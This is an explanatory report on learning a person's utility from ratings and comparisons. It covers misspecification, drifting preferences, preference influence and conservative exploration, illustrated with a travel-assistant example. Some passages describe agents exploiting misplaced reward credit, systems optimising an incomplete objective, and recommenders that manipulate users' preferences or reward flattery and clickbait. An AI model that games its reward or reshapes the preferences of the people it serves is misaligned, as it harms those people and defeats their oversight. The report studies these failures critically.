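Misplaced credit can also do more damage over a sequence of choices. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose learned reward gives slight credit to an intermediate step towards the goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward but then keeps the agent in an ordinary state for a long time. Waiting at the intermediate step earns a little every round, so the policy with the highest average learned reward waits there forever.

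### Optimising an incomplete utility

Choosing from a timetable limits the damage, since the assistant can't book anything worse than the worst train listed. A system that can reshape the options has no such limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a robot that keeps improving an objective which mentions only some of the attributes a person values. They make four main assumptions:

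- The person always prefers more of each attribute, but resources are limited.
- The robot pushes its objective as high as it can go.
- Moving the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a compact set.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall very low.

Under these assumptions, the person's utility eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the objective includes. The paper's example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If the system starts with 5 of each and optimises only the first two, it ends with about 7.1 of each of those and none of the others, so utility falls from 20 to about 14.

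The third assumption matters most, and it fails if utility and the resource limit are both linear. The robot could then trade one attribute for another at a constant rate without making the person worse off. The theorem therefore relies on diminishing returns, which a linear utility leaves out, or on rising opportunity costs. Both are common, so the theorem's reliance on them is a weak reason to dismiss the result.

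Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. The robot could hold every unmentioned attribute constant, but that is difficult when nobody has listed them. Or the person could keep revising the objective to name whatever currently matters most per unit of resource. Each revision guarantees an improvement only near the current state, and only if the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for the person to react. Combining the two remedies leads to the best state, provided that utility is concave and the resource limit is convex.

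### One set of weights for different circumstances

A missing feature can also describe the situation instead of the option. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a person's answers but is absent from the model's input. It may be the day of the week, the purpose of a trip, or which of several people answered.

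Suppose 70 per cent of a traveller's trips are for work and the rest are with a small child. A fast train is worth 0.6 on a work trip and −1 with the child, while a slower train with a family compartment is worth 0.5 on both. An assistant that doesn't know who is travelling can only learn the average ratings, which are 0.12 for the fast train and 0.5 for the slower one. It books the slower train every time, which is the best it can do with that information. If it knew who was travelling, it could average 0.57 by booking the fast train for work trips and the slower one for trips with the child.

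Learning from comparisons can lead the AI to the opposite choice. If the traveller always picks the better train for the trip at hand, the fast train wins 70 per cent of the time, and a Bradley–Terry fit ranks it first. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when all pairs are compared equally often, such a fit ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that each option wins. A slight preference on a work trip therefore counts as much as a strong one on a trip with the child.

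Noisy answers would help here. If the traveller's choices followed the Bradley–Terry model within each kind of trip, the traveller would choose the fast train only 42 per cent of the time, because they would make more mistakes when the two trains were close in value than when one was much better. The fit would then rank the slower train first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more serious example, a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers without information about grants for poorer students. Training on all users' pooled comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which helps the majority slightly and hurts the students who need them. The researchers propose learning a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide distribution suggests that something unrecorded affects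 people's judgements, but doesn't identify it.

### Detecting the gap, and paying to close it

Tracking uncertainty about the weights isn't enough to detect a missing feature, because a learner may compare possible weights with one another without checking whether any of them fits. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) proposes that a robot also estimate how well its hypotheses explain what a person does. When someone pushes the robot's arm in a way that no known objective explains, the robot gives that push less influence on what it learns. A travel assistant could likewise leave the weight on price alone when price doesn't explain a complaint. But unless the assistant also looks for a new feature, it learns little from the complaints that could be most informative.

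Ghosh and colleagues test the linear model by trying $d+1$ options repeatedly, fitting weights to the first $d$, and checking whether the fit predicts the last one. If it doesn't, their method drops the features and learns about each option separately. They tried this on search ratings from Yahoo, grouped into 500 options with 50 features. The linear model's average error was 0.15, compared with an average rating of 1.13. With 70 trials per option, the test correctly rejected the model but took 3,570 rounds. With ten trials per option, it failed to reject the model, and regret was high. The test can also miss a single exceptional option, because that option is unlikely to be in the sample.

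Detecting a small misfit takes a very large number of ratings. Suppose the travel assistant's prediction for the eleventh option is off by 0.05 and is about as noisy as the average rating it is checked against. For that gap to equal two standard errors, the assistant needs 3,200 ratings of each option, or about 35,000 in all, which is more than three times the horizon. Large omissions are much easier to find. If two trains look identical to the assistant but only one has a quiet carriage worth 0.6, 22 rides on each are enough to detect the difference.

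Such a pair is also a good occasion to ask for a new feature. If the traveller clearly prefers one of two trains that the assistant can't tell apart, the reason must lie outside its features, so it can ask what the reason is. People may name the wrong reason, but a wrong answer does little harm. An irrelevant eleventh feature raises the learning term at 10,000 decisions from 1,000 to 1,100, whereas failing to distinguish look-alike trains that differ by 0.6 loses 3,000.

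Adding many features at once is harder to justify. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) points out that even when the misfit shrinks as the number of features grows, the factor of $\sqrt d$ remains. Suppose ten extra features reduce $\varepsilon$ from 0.05 to 0.02. At 10,000 decisions, the two terms of the bound total about 2,900 for the larger model and 2,600 for the smaller one. The larger model's total becomes lower only after about 21,000 decisions, or nearly six years.

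A designer can also drop linearity and assume only that options with similar features have similar utilities. *Kernel methods* do this, and their effective number of dimensions grows with the data. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) splits the space of options into regions and fits each one separately, so that a misfit in one region doesn't distort predictions in another. Under conditions on the kernel, this removes the amplification up to logarithmic factors and leaves a misfit term of order $\varepsilon T$.

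Learning is much slower, however. For a common kernel of moderate smoothness (a Matérn kernel with $\nu=2.5$) and ten features, the learning term grows as $T^{5/6}$. Halving the average loss then takes 64 times as many decisions, compared with four times for a linear model. And a more flexible function helps only with the shape of the utility. If the assistant records nothing about noise, it still makes the same prediction for two trains with the same recorded features, even if only one has a quiet carriage.

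## When preferences change, are still forming, or respond to being asked

A linear utility function that fits a traveller's ratings this spring may fit their ratings poorly next spring, even if the assistant records every relevant feature. The weights the traveller gives those features may have drifted, the traveller may have only just discovered what they like, or the assistant's bookings and questions may have changed what they want.

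### Weights that drift

Let the weights in round $t$ be $\theta_t$, and let $B$ be the total distance they move over the horizon:

$$B=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\| .$$

A new parent whose weights change from (speed 1, comfort 0) to (speed 0, comfort 1) adds about 1.4 to $B$. *Dynamic regret* compares each choice with the best option under that day's weights, so it counts the utility lost each time an assistant books by last year's weights.

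Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2018), in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity*, proposed estimating the weights from only the last $w$ rounds. A longer window contains more outdated ratings. On average the weights move $wB/T$ during a window, which adds up to a loss of about $wB$ over $T$ rounds. A shorter window contains less information. An assistant with $w$ rounds of data loses about $d/\sqrt w$ per round, or $dT/\sqrt w$ in total. Leaving out constants and logarithms,

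$$R_T\approx wB+\frac{dT}{\sqrt w},\qquad\text{smallest at}\quad w=\Big(\frac{dT}{2B}\Big)^{2/3},\quad\text{where}\quad R_T\approx1.9\,d^{2/3}B^{1/3}T^{2/3}.$$

For ten features and 10,000 decisions, this gives:

| Total change $B$ | Best window | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6,300 | 1,890 |
| 1 | 1,357 | 4,072 |
| 10 | 292 | 8,772 |

With fixed weights, the same calculation gives a regret of 1,000. If $B$ is below 0.05, the best window is longer than the horizon, so the assistant may as well remember everything.

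With $B=1$, the assistant forgets each rating after about four and a half months, so it can never stop probing. If it starts afresh in every window and uses explore-then-commit on a round menu, it needs about 260 probes per window, or one decision in five, for as long as the traveller keeps it. With fixed weights it made 707 probes in total.

No method can do much better in the worst case. Cheung and colleagues divide the horizon into blocks of $H$ rounds and redraw the signs of many small weights at the start of each block. Nothing learned in one block helps in the next, so the learner loses about $d\sqrt H$ in each, as it would with a new traveller. Redrawing the signs moves the weights by up to $d/\sqrt H$, so a budget of $B$ allows blocks as short as about $(dT/B)^{2/3}$ rounds. The total loss is then of order $d^{2/3}B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, the same rate as in the window calculation. In the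 running example there are about five blocks of 2,154 rounds, and the traveller's weights have a length of only 0.11, so the hardest principal to serve is again a nearly indifferent one.

### A gap in the proofs

The window calculation assumes that outdated ratings distort the estimate by no more than the weights have moved. Cheung and colleagues stated this as a lemma, but it is false. Suppose the window's older ratings all come from the fast train, with features (speed 1, comfort 0), and its newer ones from a near-twin at (0.99, 0.02). In between, the person's weight on speed falls from 1 to 0.99. Even without noise, the only weights that fit both sets of ratings are a weight of 1 on speed and a weight on comfort that is almost 0.5 too low, an error almost fifty times the drift.

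Touati and Vincent (2020), in *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes*, found the gap and identified it in three later papers that reused the argument. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits*, corrected their own earlier version along with the others. The algorithms and the lower bound remain the same, but the algorithms' proven regret is now of order $d^{7/8}B^{1/4}T^{3/4}$.

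The correction weakened the proven rate, but later work has recovered most of the difference. The table gives the value of each rate for ten features, 10,000 decisions and $B=1$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Result | Rate | Value | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound (Cheung and colleagues) | $d^{2/3}B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | 2,150 | |
| Windows, restarts or fading weights (corrected) | $d^{7/8}B^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ | 7,500 | $B$ known |
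| Fading weights, better analysis (2026) | $d^{3/4}B^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ | 5,620 | $B$ known |
| Change detection (2021) | $d\,B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | 4,640 | Same menu every round |
| Restarts that allow for misfit (2026) | $d^{5/6}B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | 3,160 | $B$ known |

The third row comes from *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (Wang, Zhao and Zhou, 2026). Its method gradually reduces the influence of old ratings instead of dropping them all at a cut-off, which suits gradual drift.

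The last row comes from *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which treats drift as a kind of misspecification. Suppose the assistant restarts every $n$ rounds and treats the weights as fixed in between. If no option's feature vector is longer than one, the assistant misjudges an option's utility by at most the distance the weights move within the block. A learner designed for misfit loses about $d\sqrt n$ per block plus $\sqrt d\,n$ times that distance. Over all blocks, these losses add up to $dT/\sqrt n+\sqrt d\,nB$. The factor $\sqrt d$ in the second term is the amplification of misfit, and it favors shorter blocks, of about 630 rounds in the running example. The full bound also includes the ordinary $d\sqrt T$, which adds another 1,000 here. The theorem allows menus to depend on earlier bookings, which suits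 a travel assistant, but it does not allow the path of the weights to depend on them.

An assistant can rarely know $B$ in advance. Cheung and colleagues let a second bandit algorithm choose the window length from the results of earlier blocks, which adds a term of order $T^{3/4}$. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) avoids this term on fixed menus by scheduling copies of an ordinary algorithm for different durations and always following the shortest one running. Short copies detect large changes quickly, and longer copies detect small ones.

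Detecting changes is most useful when they are abrupt. If the weights stay constant over each of $L$ stretches, Wei and Luo's method has regret of order $d\sqrt{LT}$. In the running example, that is about 1,410 for a traveller whose preferences change once, when a child arrives. Forgetting at a fixed rate gives regret of order $L^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ at best, because the assistant keeps discarding good ratings even in years when the preferences stay the same. Rumi and Cesa-Bianchi (2026), in *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret for Unconstrained Linear Bandits*, reached the optimal rate without knowing the number of changes, even when losses follow no statistical pattern. However, their learner may choose any point in space, while a travel assistant can choose only from the options in the timetable.

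If a long record has already settled seven of the ten dimensions, the method of Lazzaretto and colleagues can apply a sliding window only to the other three. The formula then gives a window of 608 rounds and a regret of about 1,820 instead of 4,072.

### People who are still finding out what they like

Someone who has never taken a night train can't tell the assistant how much they would like it. Their choices reflect beliefs based on a few trips, and those beliefs improve with experience even if the underlying preference weights never change.

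*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this situation. In each round the person requests an option, the robot grants the request or substitutes another option, and the person experiences the result. The robot sees the requests but never the person's satisfaction.

Helping someone who already knows their preferences is easy, even if they make mistakes. Suppose a traveller requests the better of two trains on 70 per cent of mornings, independently each time, and the trains differ in value by 0.3. A robot that always books whichever train the traveller has requested more often has an expected total regret of less than 4, however long it runs.

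The same robot can fail forever with a traveller who is still learning. Suppose the comfortable train is truly worth 0.8 and the fast one 0.5, but a baby cries throughout the traveller's first trip on the comfortable train. A traveller who goes by experience alone will then request the fast train every morning. The robot soon selects it every time too, so the traveller never takes the comfortable train again and the mistake is never corrected. Chan and colleagues proved that this kind of failure has a positive probability.

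The robot can help successfully if the traveller requests the option with the best average experience so far more often than any other, which is a fairly weak condition. The robot then books every option now and then so that the traveller can learn about it, and otherwise follows the most common request. The rate of these exploratory bookings falls towards zero, but they never stop. The traveller eventually gets an accurate impression of every option, and the average loss per round goes to zero.

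To learn faster, the robot needs requests that reveal a lot about the person's experiences, and people who choose well don't necessarily make such requests. For example, a traveller might request the same train after a good trip and a random different one after a bad trip. This rule, *win-stay-lose-shift*, performs poorly on its own, because even the best train has bad days and the traveller keeps leaving it. But if every trip is either good or bad, the robot can infer from each request exactly how the last trip went, and can run the best available bandit algorithm as if the traveller had rated each trip.

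Chan and colleagues tested this in simulations with four options and 50 rounds, each earning a reward of 0 or 1. They trained one robot for each way of learning, and another that assumed the person already knew the best option and only made random mistakes. The table shows the change in total reward compared with no assistance.

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot with the right model | Robot that assumes the person already knows |
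|---|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Upper credible limit, a model of human choice | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Best average so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Gittins index, a near-optimal method | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With the robot's help, win-stay-lose-shift had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unaided method. Across twelve ways of choosing, assisted regret was lower when the person's first five requests contained more information about the best option (a correlation of −0.82). The small loss in the last row came from imperfect training, since a robot can always match an unaided person by granting every request.

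These simulated people followed simple rules, and the robots in the middle column were given the right rule. A robot trained for the wrong kind of learner often did harm. The more useful lesson may be that a travel assistant should ask how the trip went, because a truthful answer supplies the missing information whatever rule the traveller follows.

Correcting for a person's known bias doesn't guarantee an improvement. In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021), a robot had an exact model of how a simulated person overweighted losses and small probabilities, and corrected for it. When the risky option was better, the correction raised average reward from 81.98 to 84.12, which was not quite statistically significant. When the safe option was better, it significantly reduced average reward, from 161.41 to 159.18, because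 the person's caution happened to suit the situation.

A recommender system has less control, since it can only propose options. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies users who accept a recommendation unless their experience clearly favours something else. The system receives only acceptances and rejections. It needs on the order of $1/\delta$ recommendations to find the best option with an error probability of $\delta$, and no method can improve on this rate. With ratings, it would need only on the order of $\log(1/\delta)$. Reducing the error probability from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent therefore takes ten times as many recommendations with acceptances and rejections, but only one and a half times as many with ratings.

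An inexperienced user may reject the best option after a little bad luck, and a system that learns only from what people accept can't tell such a rejection from a well-founded one. Yao and colleagues therefore begin with a long phase in which the system mainly lets the user gather experience. The system treats a rejection as final only after this phase. For twenty options and a 5 per cent error in the final phase, by their formula, the first phase must last for 800 accepted recommendations if the user explores at the standard rate. If the user is more curious, with margins of uncertainty about 40 per cent wider, 28 are enough, though the system later takes longer to separate close contenders.

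### Preferences that take shape when somebody asks

A learner that asks questions usually assumes the answers already exist. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviewed two decades of evidence that people often construct their preferences while answering. Questions that should be equivalent can produce opposite rankings. For example, a person may choose one option but put a higher price on the other. Simon (2008) describes the same instability within a single decision, where people revise their preferences before they choose.

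*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reported six experiments on where such answers come from. In one of them, which *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* describes, business students first said whether they would buy wine, chocolates, books and computer equipment, each at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Those digits are practically random, but they influenced how much the students were willing to pay. Students with numbers in the lowest fifth valued one bottle of wine at $8.64 on average, and those in the highest fifth valued it at $27.91.

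The students still put higher prices on better products, whatever number they had started from. This is a serious problem for an assistant that checks a traveller's answers for consistency. Suppose the assistant first asks whether the traveller would pay 60 euros to save an hour, and the question leads the traveller to value time at 30 euros an hour instead of 15. All the later answers may fit a linear utility perfectly, and asking more questions would only make the assistant more certain of 30.

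Ariely and colleagues found that experience with a product did not reduce the effect. Its usual size is uncertain, since Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List found a much weaker effect when they repeated one of the experiments in 2014. A designer can measure it by randomly varying the first question across travellers. If those who started with 60 euros end up with a higher estimated value of time than those who started with 10, the difference comes from the questions. Changing the type of question may also help. According to *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice*, the way options are presented affects stated prices less than it affects choices. But the random digits changed stated prices, so neither kind of question is neutral.

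Questions can also change what people do afterwards. In 1993, Vicki Morwitz, Eric Johnson and David Schmittlein found that households asked whether they intended to buy a car went on to buy one about a third more often than households that were not asked. Later estimates of this *question–behaviour effect* are modest. A 2016 meta-analysis of 116 tests by Chantelle Wood and colleagues put it at 0.24 standard deviations, and a 2015 review of randomised trials on health behaviour by Angela Rodrigues and colleagues put it at 0.09. If half of all people would have done something without being asked, effects of these sizes would raise that share to about 59 and 54 per cent.

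One such question hardly affects a traveller. But an assistant chooses its questions systematically, and most methods for choosing them favour features it knows little about. If being asked about an option, such as a night train, makes the traveller slightly more likely to choose it, the assistant steers the traveller towards whatever it is uncertain about, even though its designer did not intend this.

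### When a booking changes the value of the next one

Bookings can affect later utility even when nobody asks anything. A scenic route is less enjoyable on the fifth morning in a row, and more enjoyable again after a break. *Rebounding Bandits* (Liu Leqi and colleagues, 2021) models this as satiation with an option, which builds up each time the person gets it and fades when they don't.

Suppose the scenic route is worth $0.8-0.4s$, where $s$ is the traveller's current satiation with it. Each morning, $s$ is half its value on the previous morning, plus 0.5 if the traveller took the scenic route then. The fast route is always worth 0.5. If the traveller takes the scenic route every day, its value falls to 0.4, which is worse than always taking the fast route. Alternating between the two routes is better than either, with an average of 0.58.

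Dynamic regret ranks these methods wrongly. An assistant that always books the better route for that morning settles into two scenic trips followed by one fast trip. Its average utility is only 0.55, but its dynamic regret is zero because each booking was the best at the time. The alternating assistant takes the fast route when the scenic one would be slightly better that day, so its regret is about 170 over 10,000 mornings, but its traveller gets about 360 more units of utility.

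In this example, total utility still shows which assistant is better, because the traveller's tastes stay the same. That is no longer true once the bookings change the weights. Suppose a traveller at first values the comfortable train at 0.8 and the fast one at 0.5, and the assistant books only fast trains. After a year the traveller has grown used to them and values the comfortable train at only 0.4. Dynamic regret is now zero each day. The traveller is still losing 0.3 a day by the original weights, but by the new weights the fast train was the better choice from the start. The regret bounds for drifting weights exclude this case, because they assume that the assistant's choices don't affect how the weights change.

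### Which weights should count

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) extend the standard model of sequential decisions so that actions can change the person's reward function as well as the world. They compare eight ways to score an assistant's behaviour. In this report's terms, the eight differ mainly in whose weights they use to evaluate round $t$.

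| Yardstick | What evaluates round $t$ | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The weights in that round, $\theta_t$ | Rewards making the person easier to satisfy |
| Final | The weights at the end, $\theta_T$ | Ignores every earlier view, so it gives even more reason for influence |
| Initial | The weights at the start, $\theta_0$ | Can lock the person into old preferences or make them miserable |
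| Natural shifts | The weights the person would have had without the assistant | Gives up on improving preferences beyond their natural course, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time | $\theta_t$, but the assistant must leave the natural course of the weights unchanged | May permit little except doing nothing |
| Myopic | $\theta_t$, with no regard for later rounds | Limits what the assistant can do, and still allows some influence |
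| Privileged | One set of weights $\theta^*$ that somebody declares correct | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set of weights the person could come to have | Often only inaction qualifies |

To meet the last criterion, a policy must score at least as high as leaving the person alone under all those possible weights. The chosen policy must also be one that no other policy beats under some weights without scoring lower under others.

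Two of Carroll and colleagues' examples illustrate the main conflict, which is whether to judge outcomes by a person's initial preferences or by the preferences they have at the time. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but exposure would make him want to. His first exposure scores −100, and each later one scores +100 by his new preferences. A system that maximises real-time reward over more than two rounds therefore shows them to him. Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would prevent this, but the same rule fails Derek, whose great ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life if he became one. An assistant that follows his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him at it, however unhappy he is.

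Influencing a person's preferences, like probing them, can raise total reward because a loss now can bring a gain in every later round. If 50 unwelcome bookings lose 0.3 each but change the traveller's preferences so that each of the remaining 9,950 rounds yields 0.1 more, the assistant gives up 15 and gains 995. Carroll and colleagues proved a general version for people whose preferences can change once and never change back. If the long-run average real-time reward is higher after the change, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy causes the change.

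Shortening the horizon removes that incentive but can create others. A system that optimizes only for the next click will choose clickbait, because it doesn't count the trust it loses later. A longer horizon would include that loss, but it would also make slow manipulation possible and worthwhile.

Developers already choose among these yardsticks, usually without meaning to. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to real-time reward. Standard training on human feedback resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, by which time flattery or a confident tone may have influenced them. Learning a reward model once and then optimising it over long interactions resembles initial reward.

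With the feedback available, some standards for judging the assistant are much harder to apply than others. A traveller's rating reflects their current weights, so it can be used to score the assistant in real time. The assistant can learn the initial weights only before it has changed them, and it never observes the weights the traveller would have had without it. A company could estimate roughly how those weights would have changed by studying similar travellers who book for themselves, but that gives a group average rather than one person's preferences.

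An assistant can receive the same ratings from a traveller who misjudged the night train and from one whose tastes changed. Suppose a traveller rates the idea of the night train at −0.2 compared with the usual train, but rates it at 0.3 after three trips. If they had been wrong about how well they would sleep, their weights never changed, and the probes helped them discover what they wanted. If the trips gave them a new taste, the case has the same structure as Bob's. An assistant that follows the initial yardstick or ParetoUD would then reject the trips, while one that follows real-time or final reward would recommend them.

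Carroll and colleagues similarly note that the influence in their own example can seem desirable if the same numbers come with a different story. They conclude that designers must either accept very cautious assistants or decide for themselves which kinds of influence are legitimate. They also point out that people often help one another acceptably without a theory that settles which influence is legitimate. An assistant can copy part of what people do by telling the traveller beforehand that a few night trains might change their mind, and letting them decide whether to try.

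## When a probe can do lasting harm

A traveller who tries a few night trains and hates them loses some sleep, but no later booking can make up for missing a parent's funeral because the assistant was testing a twelve-minute connection. Regret measures both losses on one scale and adds them up, which treats the missed funeral as something that enough good bookings could offset.

Suppose missing the funeral counts as a loss of 300. One assistant causes this in the first week and makes no other mistake in 10,000 decisions. Another loses 0.1 on every decision and never does anything worse. Total regret is 300 for the first and 1,000 for the second, so by this measure the first is much better. Its average loss per decision also shrinks to zero as the number of decisions grows. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that sublinear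 regret allows mistakes of any size as long as the average goes to zero.

Optimism makes an early disaster more likely. Suppose the assistant values the usual fifty-minute connection at 0.5, give or take 0.1. It has never booked a twelve-minute one, which it values at −0.5, give or take 1.5. An optimistic assistant compares the highest plausible values, 0.6 and 1.0, and books the tight connection. That connection's lowest plausible value, −2, doesn't affect the choice. If the assistant knew even less about tight connections, the margin would be wider and the option would look even better.

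### A budget for losses

One remedy is to compare the learner with a *baseline*, a trusted existing way of acting, such as the trains the traveller used to book. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, studied a company that wants to try new strategies while keeping its revenue above a fixed level at all times. Earlier work had required this only at one fixed date in the future. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), by Kazerouni and coauthors, extended the idea to linear utilities. If $b_i$ is the baseline's choice in round $i$, the learner must satisfy

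$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}u(x_i)\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^{t}u(b_i)\qquad\text{for every round }t.$$

The number $\alpha$ is the share of the baseline's utility that the principal is willing to risk. Kazerouni and coauthors' algorithm, CLUCB, finds the option an optimistic learner would take. It takes that option if the constraint would still hold under the worst weights that fit the data. Otherwise it takes the baseline.

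With $\alpha=0.1$ and a usual train worth 0.5, each ride on the usual train adds 0.05 to the budget. A probe that might be worth as little as −0.5 could fall 0.95 short of the required 0.45, so the assistant must first take the usual train 19 times. The twelve-minute connection, with a worst plausible value of −2, requires 49 rides on the usual train first.

This caution adds regret, but only up to a fixed amount, however long the horizon. Roughly, during $t$ rounds of ordinary learning, the assistant may fall about $d\sqrt t$ short of the baseline, while the permitted shortfall grows as $0.05t$. With ten features, the permitted shortfall is larger after 40,000 decisions, and from then on the assistant doesn't need the usual train to stay within the limit. If the usual train is worse than the best one by 0.3, the extra regret is at most 12,000 over any horizon. This bound is of little use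 to a traveller with 10,000 decisions to make, who would lose only 3,000 by never leaving the usual train. Halving $\alpha$ quadruples the 40,000-decision wait.

In simulations, *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) found that an ordinary optimistic learner exceeded this budget for a time, while learners bound by the constraint in every round never did. The paper also tested a looser version that checks the budget only at set times and could exceed it between checks.

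Returning to the baseline helps less when earlier choices affect the options available later. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the baseline may then not add to the budget right away. If the assistant has booked a hotel an hour from the station, the traveller still starts the next morning an hour away, even if the assistant goes back to the traveller's usual habits.

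The assistant can also build up enough budget to risk a disaster. After about 6,000 rides on the usual train, it has 300 units, enough to pass the test for an option that might cause the missed funeral. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2019) prevents this by requiring every choice to clear a minimum value with high probability. The learner can then explore only near the baseline, and only if the minimum is below the baseline's value. For example, if the weights have length at most one, moving the features by a distance of 0.1 changes utility by at most 0.1. If the usual train is worth 0.5 and the minimum is 0.4, the assistant can safely try any option on the timetable whose features are within 0.1 of the usual train's.

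### A baseline for comparisons

All these tests require a rough estimate of how good an option is in absolute terms, which comparisons never provide. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) shows how CLUCB's safety test can fail without one.

In their example, each option has two features. The first is always 1, and the second is a random number between 0 and 1. With $\alpha=0.05$, the true weights are 0.5 and about 0.24, so every option is worth at least 0.5. The baseline is always the worse of the two options on the menu, so no choice can be unsafe. But the first feature cancels out of every comparison, so 0 always remains a plausible value for its weight. Because the copied test has to allow for that possibility, it counts each of the learner's own choices as worth at most 0.24, while it counts the baseline at its known value, which is at least 0.5.

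As long as the confidence margins hold, the learner therefore falls back on the baseline in at least 47.5 per cent of rounds, however much data it has. Its regret grows linearly, though the proved loss is small, at about 0.0017 per round. Deb and colleagues note that a test of this kind would work if the learner used the baseline's known utility to measure every option relative to the baseline, because the shared part would then cancel.

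They choose a different measure, which needs no absolute utilities. An option's *score* $s(x)$ is the chance that it would beat the best option on the menu. The best option scores one half, and one that is worse by 0.5 scores 0.378. For displayed pairs $(x_i,x_i')$, the constraint is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\max\{s_i(x_i),s_i(x_i')\}\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^{t}s_i(b_i)\qquad\text{for every round }t.$$

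Their algorithm for linear utilities, MaxInP-BC, adds a budget to Saha's Maximum-Informative-Pair. Each round goes as follows.

1. Find the pair that Saha's algorithm would show, which is the most uncertain pair among the options that may still be the best. From that uncertainty, compute a limit $c$ on how much worse than the best any of these options can be.
2. The better option in the pair then scores at least $\tfrac12-c/4$. Show the pair if adding $\tfrac12-c/4-(1-\alpha)s(b)$ to the budget leaves it at zero or above.
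3. Otherwise, show the baseline next to whichever of these options differs from it by the most uncertain amount, and add $\alpha s(b)$ to the budget.

Suppose the baseline scores 0.378 and $\alpha$ is 0.05. Showing a pair with $c=1$ takes 0.109 from the budget, and each fallback adds 0.019, so the assistant needs six fallbacks before it can show that pair. If $c$ is below 0.56, showing the pair adds to the budget, so the assistant needs no fallbacks first.

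Showing the baseline against itself would be safe but uninformative, so the assistant would stop learning just when it is too uncertain to do anything else. Ratings don't have this problem. The fallback solves it by pairing the baseline with another option, and any option is allowed because the constraint counts only the better of the two. The comparison with the chosen partner is at least half as uncertain as the rejected pair, so it still teaches the assistant something useful.

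Let $\Delta$ be the most by which the baseline can fall short of the best option, and $\underline s$ the baseline's score in that case. With κ as one over the smallest slope of the logistic curve, the theorem bounds regret by a quantity of order

$$\kappa d\sqrt T+\frac{\kappa^2\,\Delta\, d^2}{\alpha^2\,\underline s^{\,2}},$$

up to logarithms. (The paper's abstract has $\sqrt\kappa$ in the first term, which is better than the theorem proves.) The second term is the price of the constraint, and it doesn't depend on the horizon. Deb and colleagues conclude that safety costs a negligible amount over long horizons. In the running example, with κ about 5, $\Delta=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the first term is 5,000 and the second is about 3.5 million. The horizon would have to reach roughly five billion decisions before the second term became the smaller one, so the theorem can't show that caution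 is cheap for one traveller.

The simulations are better evidence of that. Each ran for 10,000 rounds on 50 random problems. The *safety ratio* is the total score of the better displayed options divided by the baseline's total. Deb and colleagues also tested a second algorithm, BTIGW-BC, which doesn't require utilities to be linear. It keeps a similar budget but uses a general prediction method instead of a confidence ellipsoid.

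| | Linear utilities | General utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Required safety ratio | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Ordinary learner's ratio early on | 0.839 | 0.862 |
| Rounds it spent below the requirement | about 100 | about 190 |
| Conservative learner's lowest ratio | 0.991 | 1.014 |
| Conservative learner's regret, relative to the ordinary learner's | 1.39 times | 2.69 times |
| Regret from always using the baseline, relative to the conservative learner's | 3.5 times | 2.47 times |

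In the linear test, the conservative learner used error margins at 5 per cent of their theoretical width, a setting tuned on separate problems. The proof doesn't cover margins that narrow, so the learner's perfect safety record is an experimental finding. As written, the algorithm also needs the baseline's score in advance, but Deb and colleagues prove that upper and lower limits on the score are enough.

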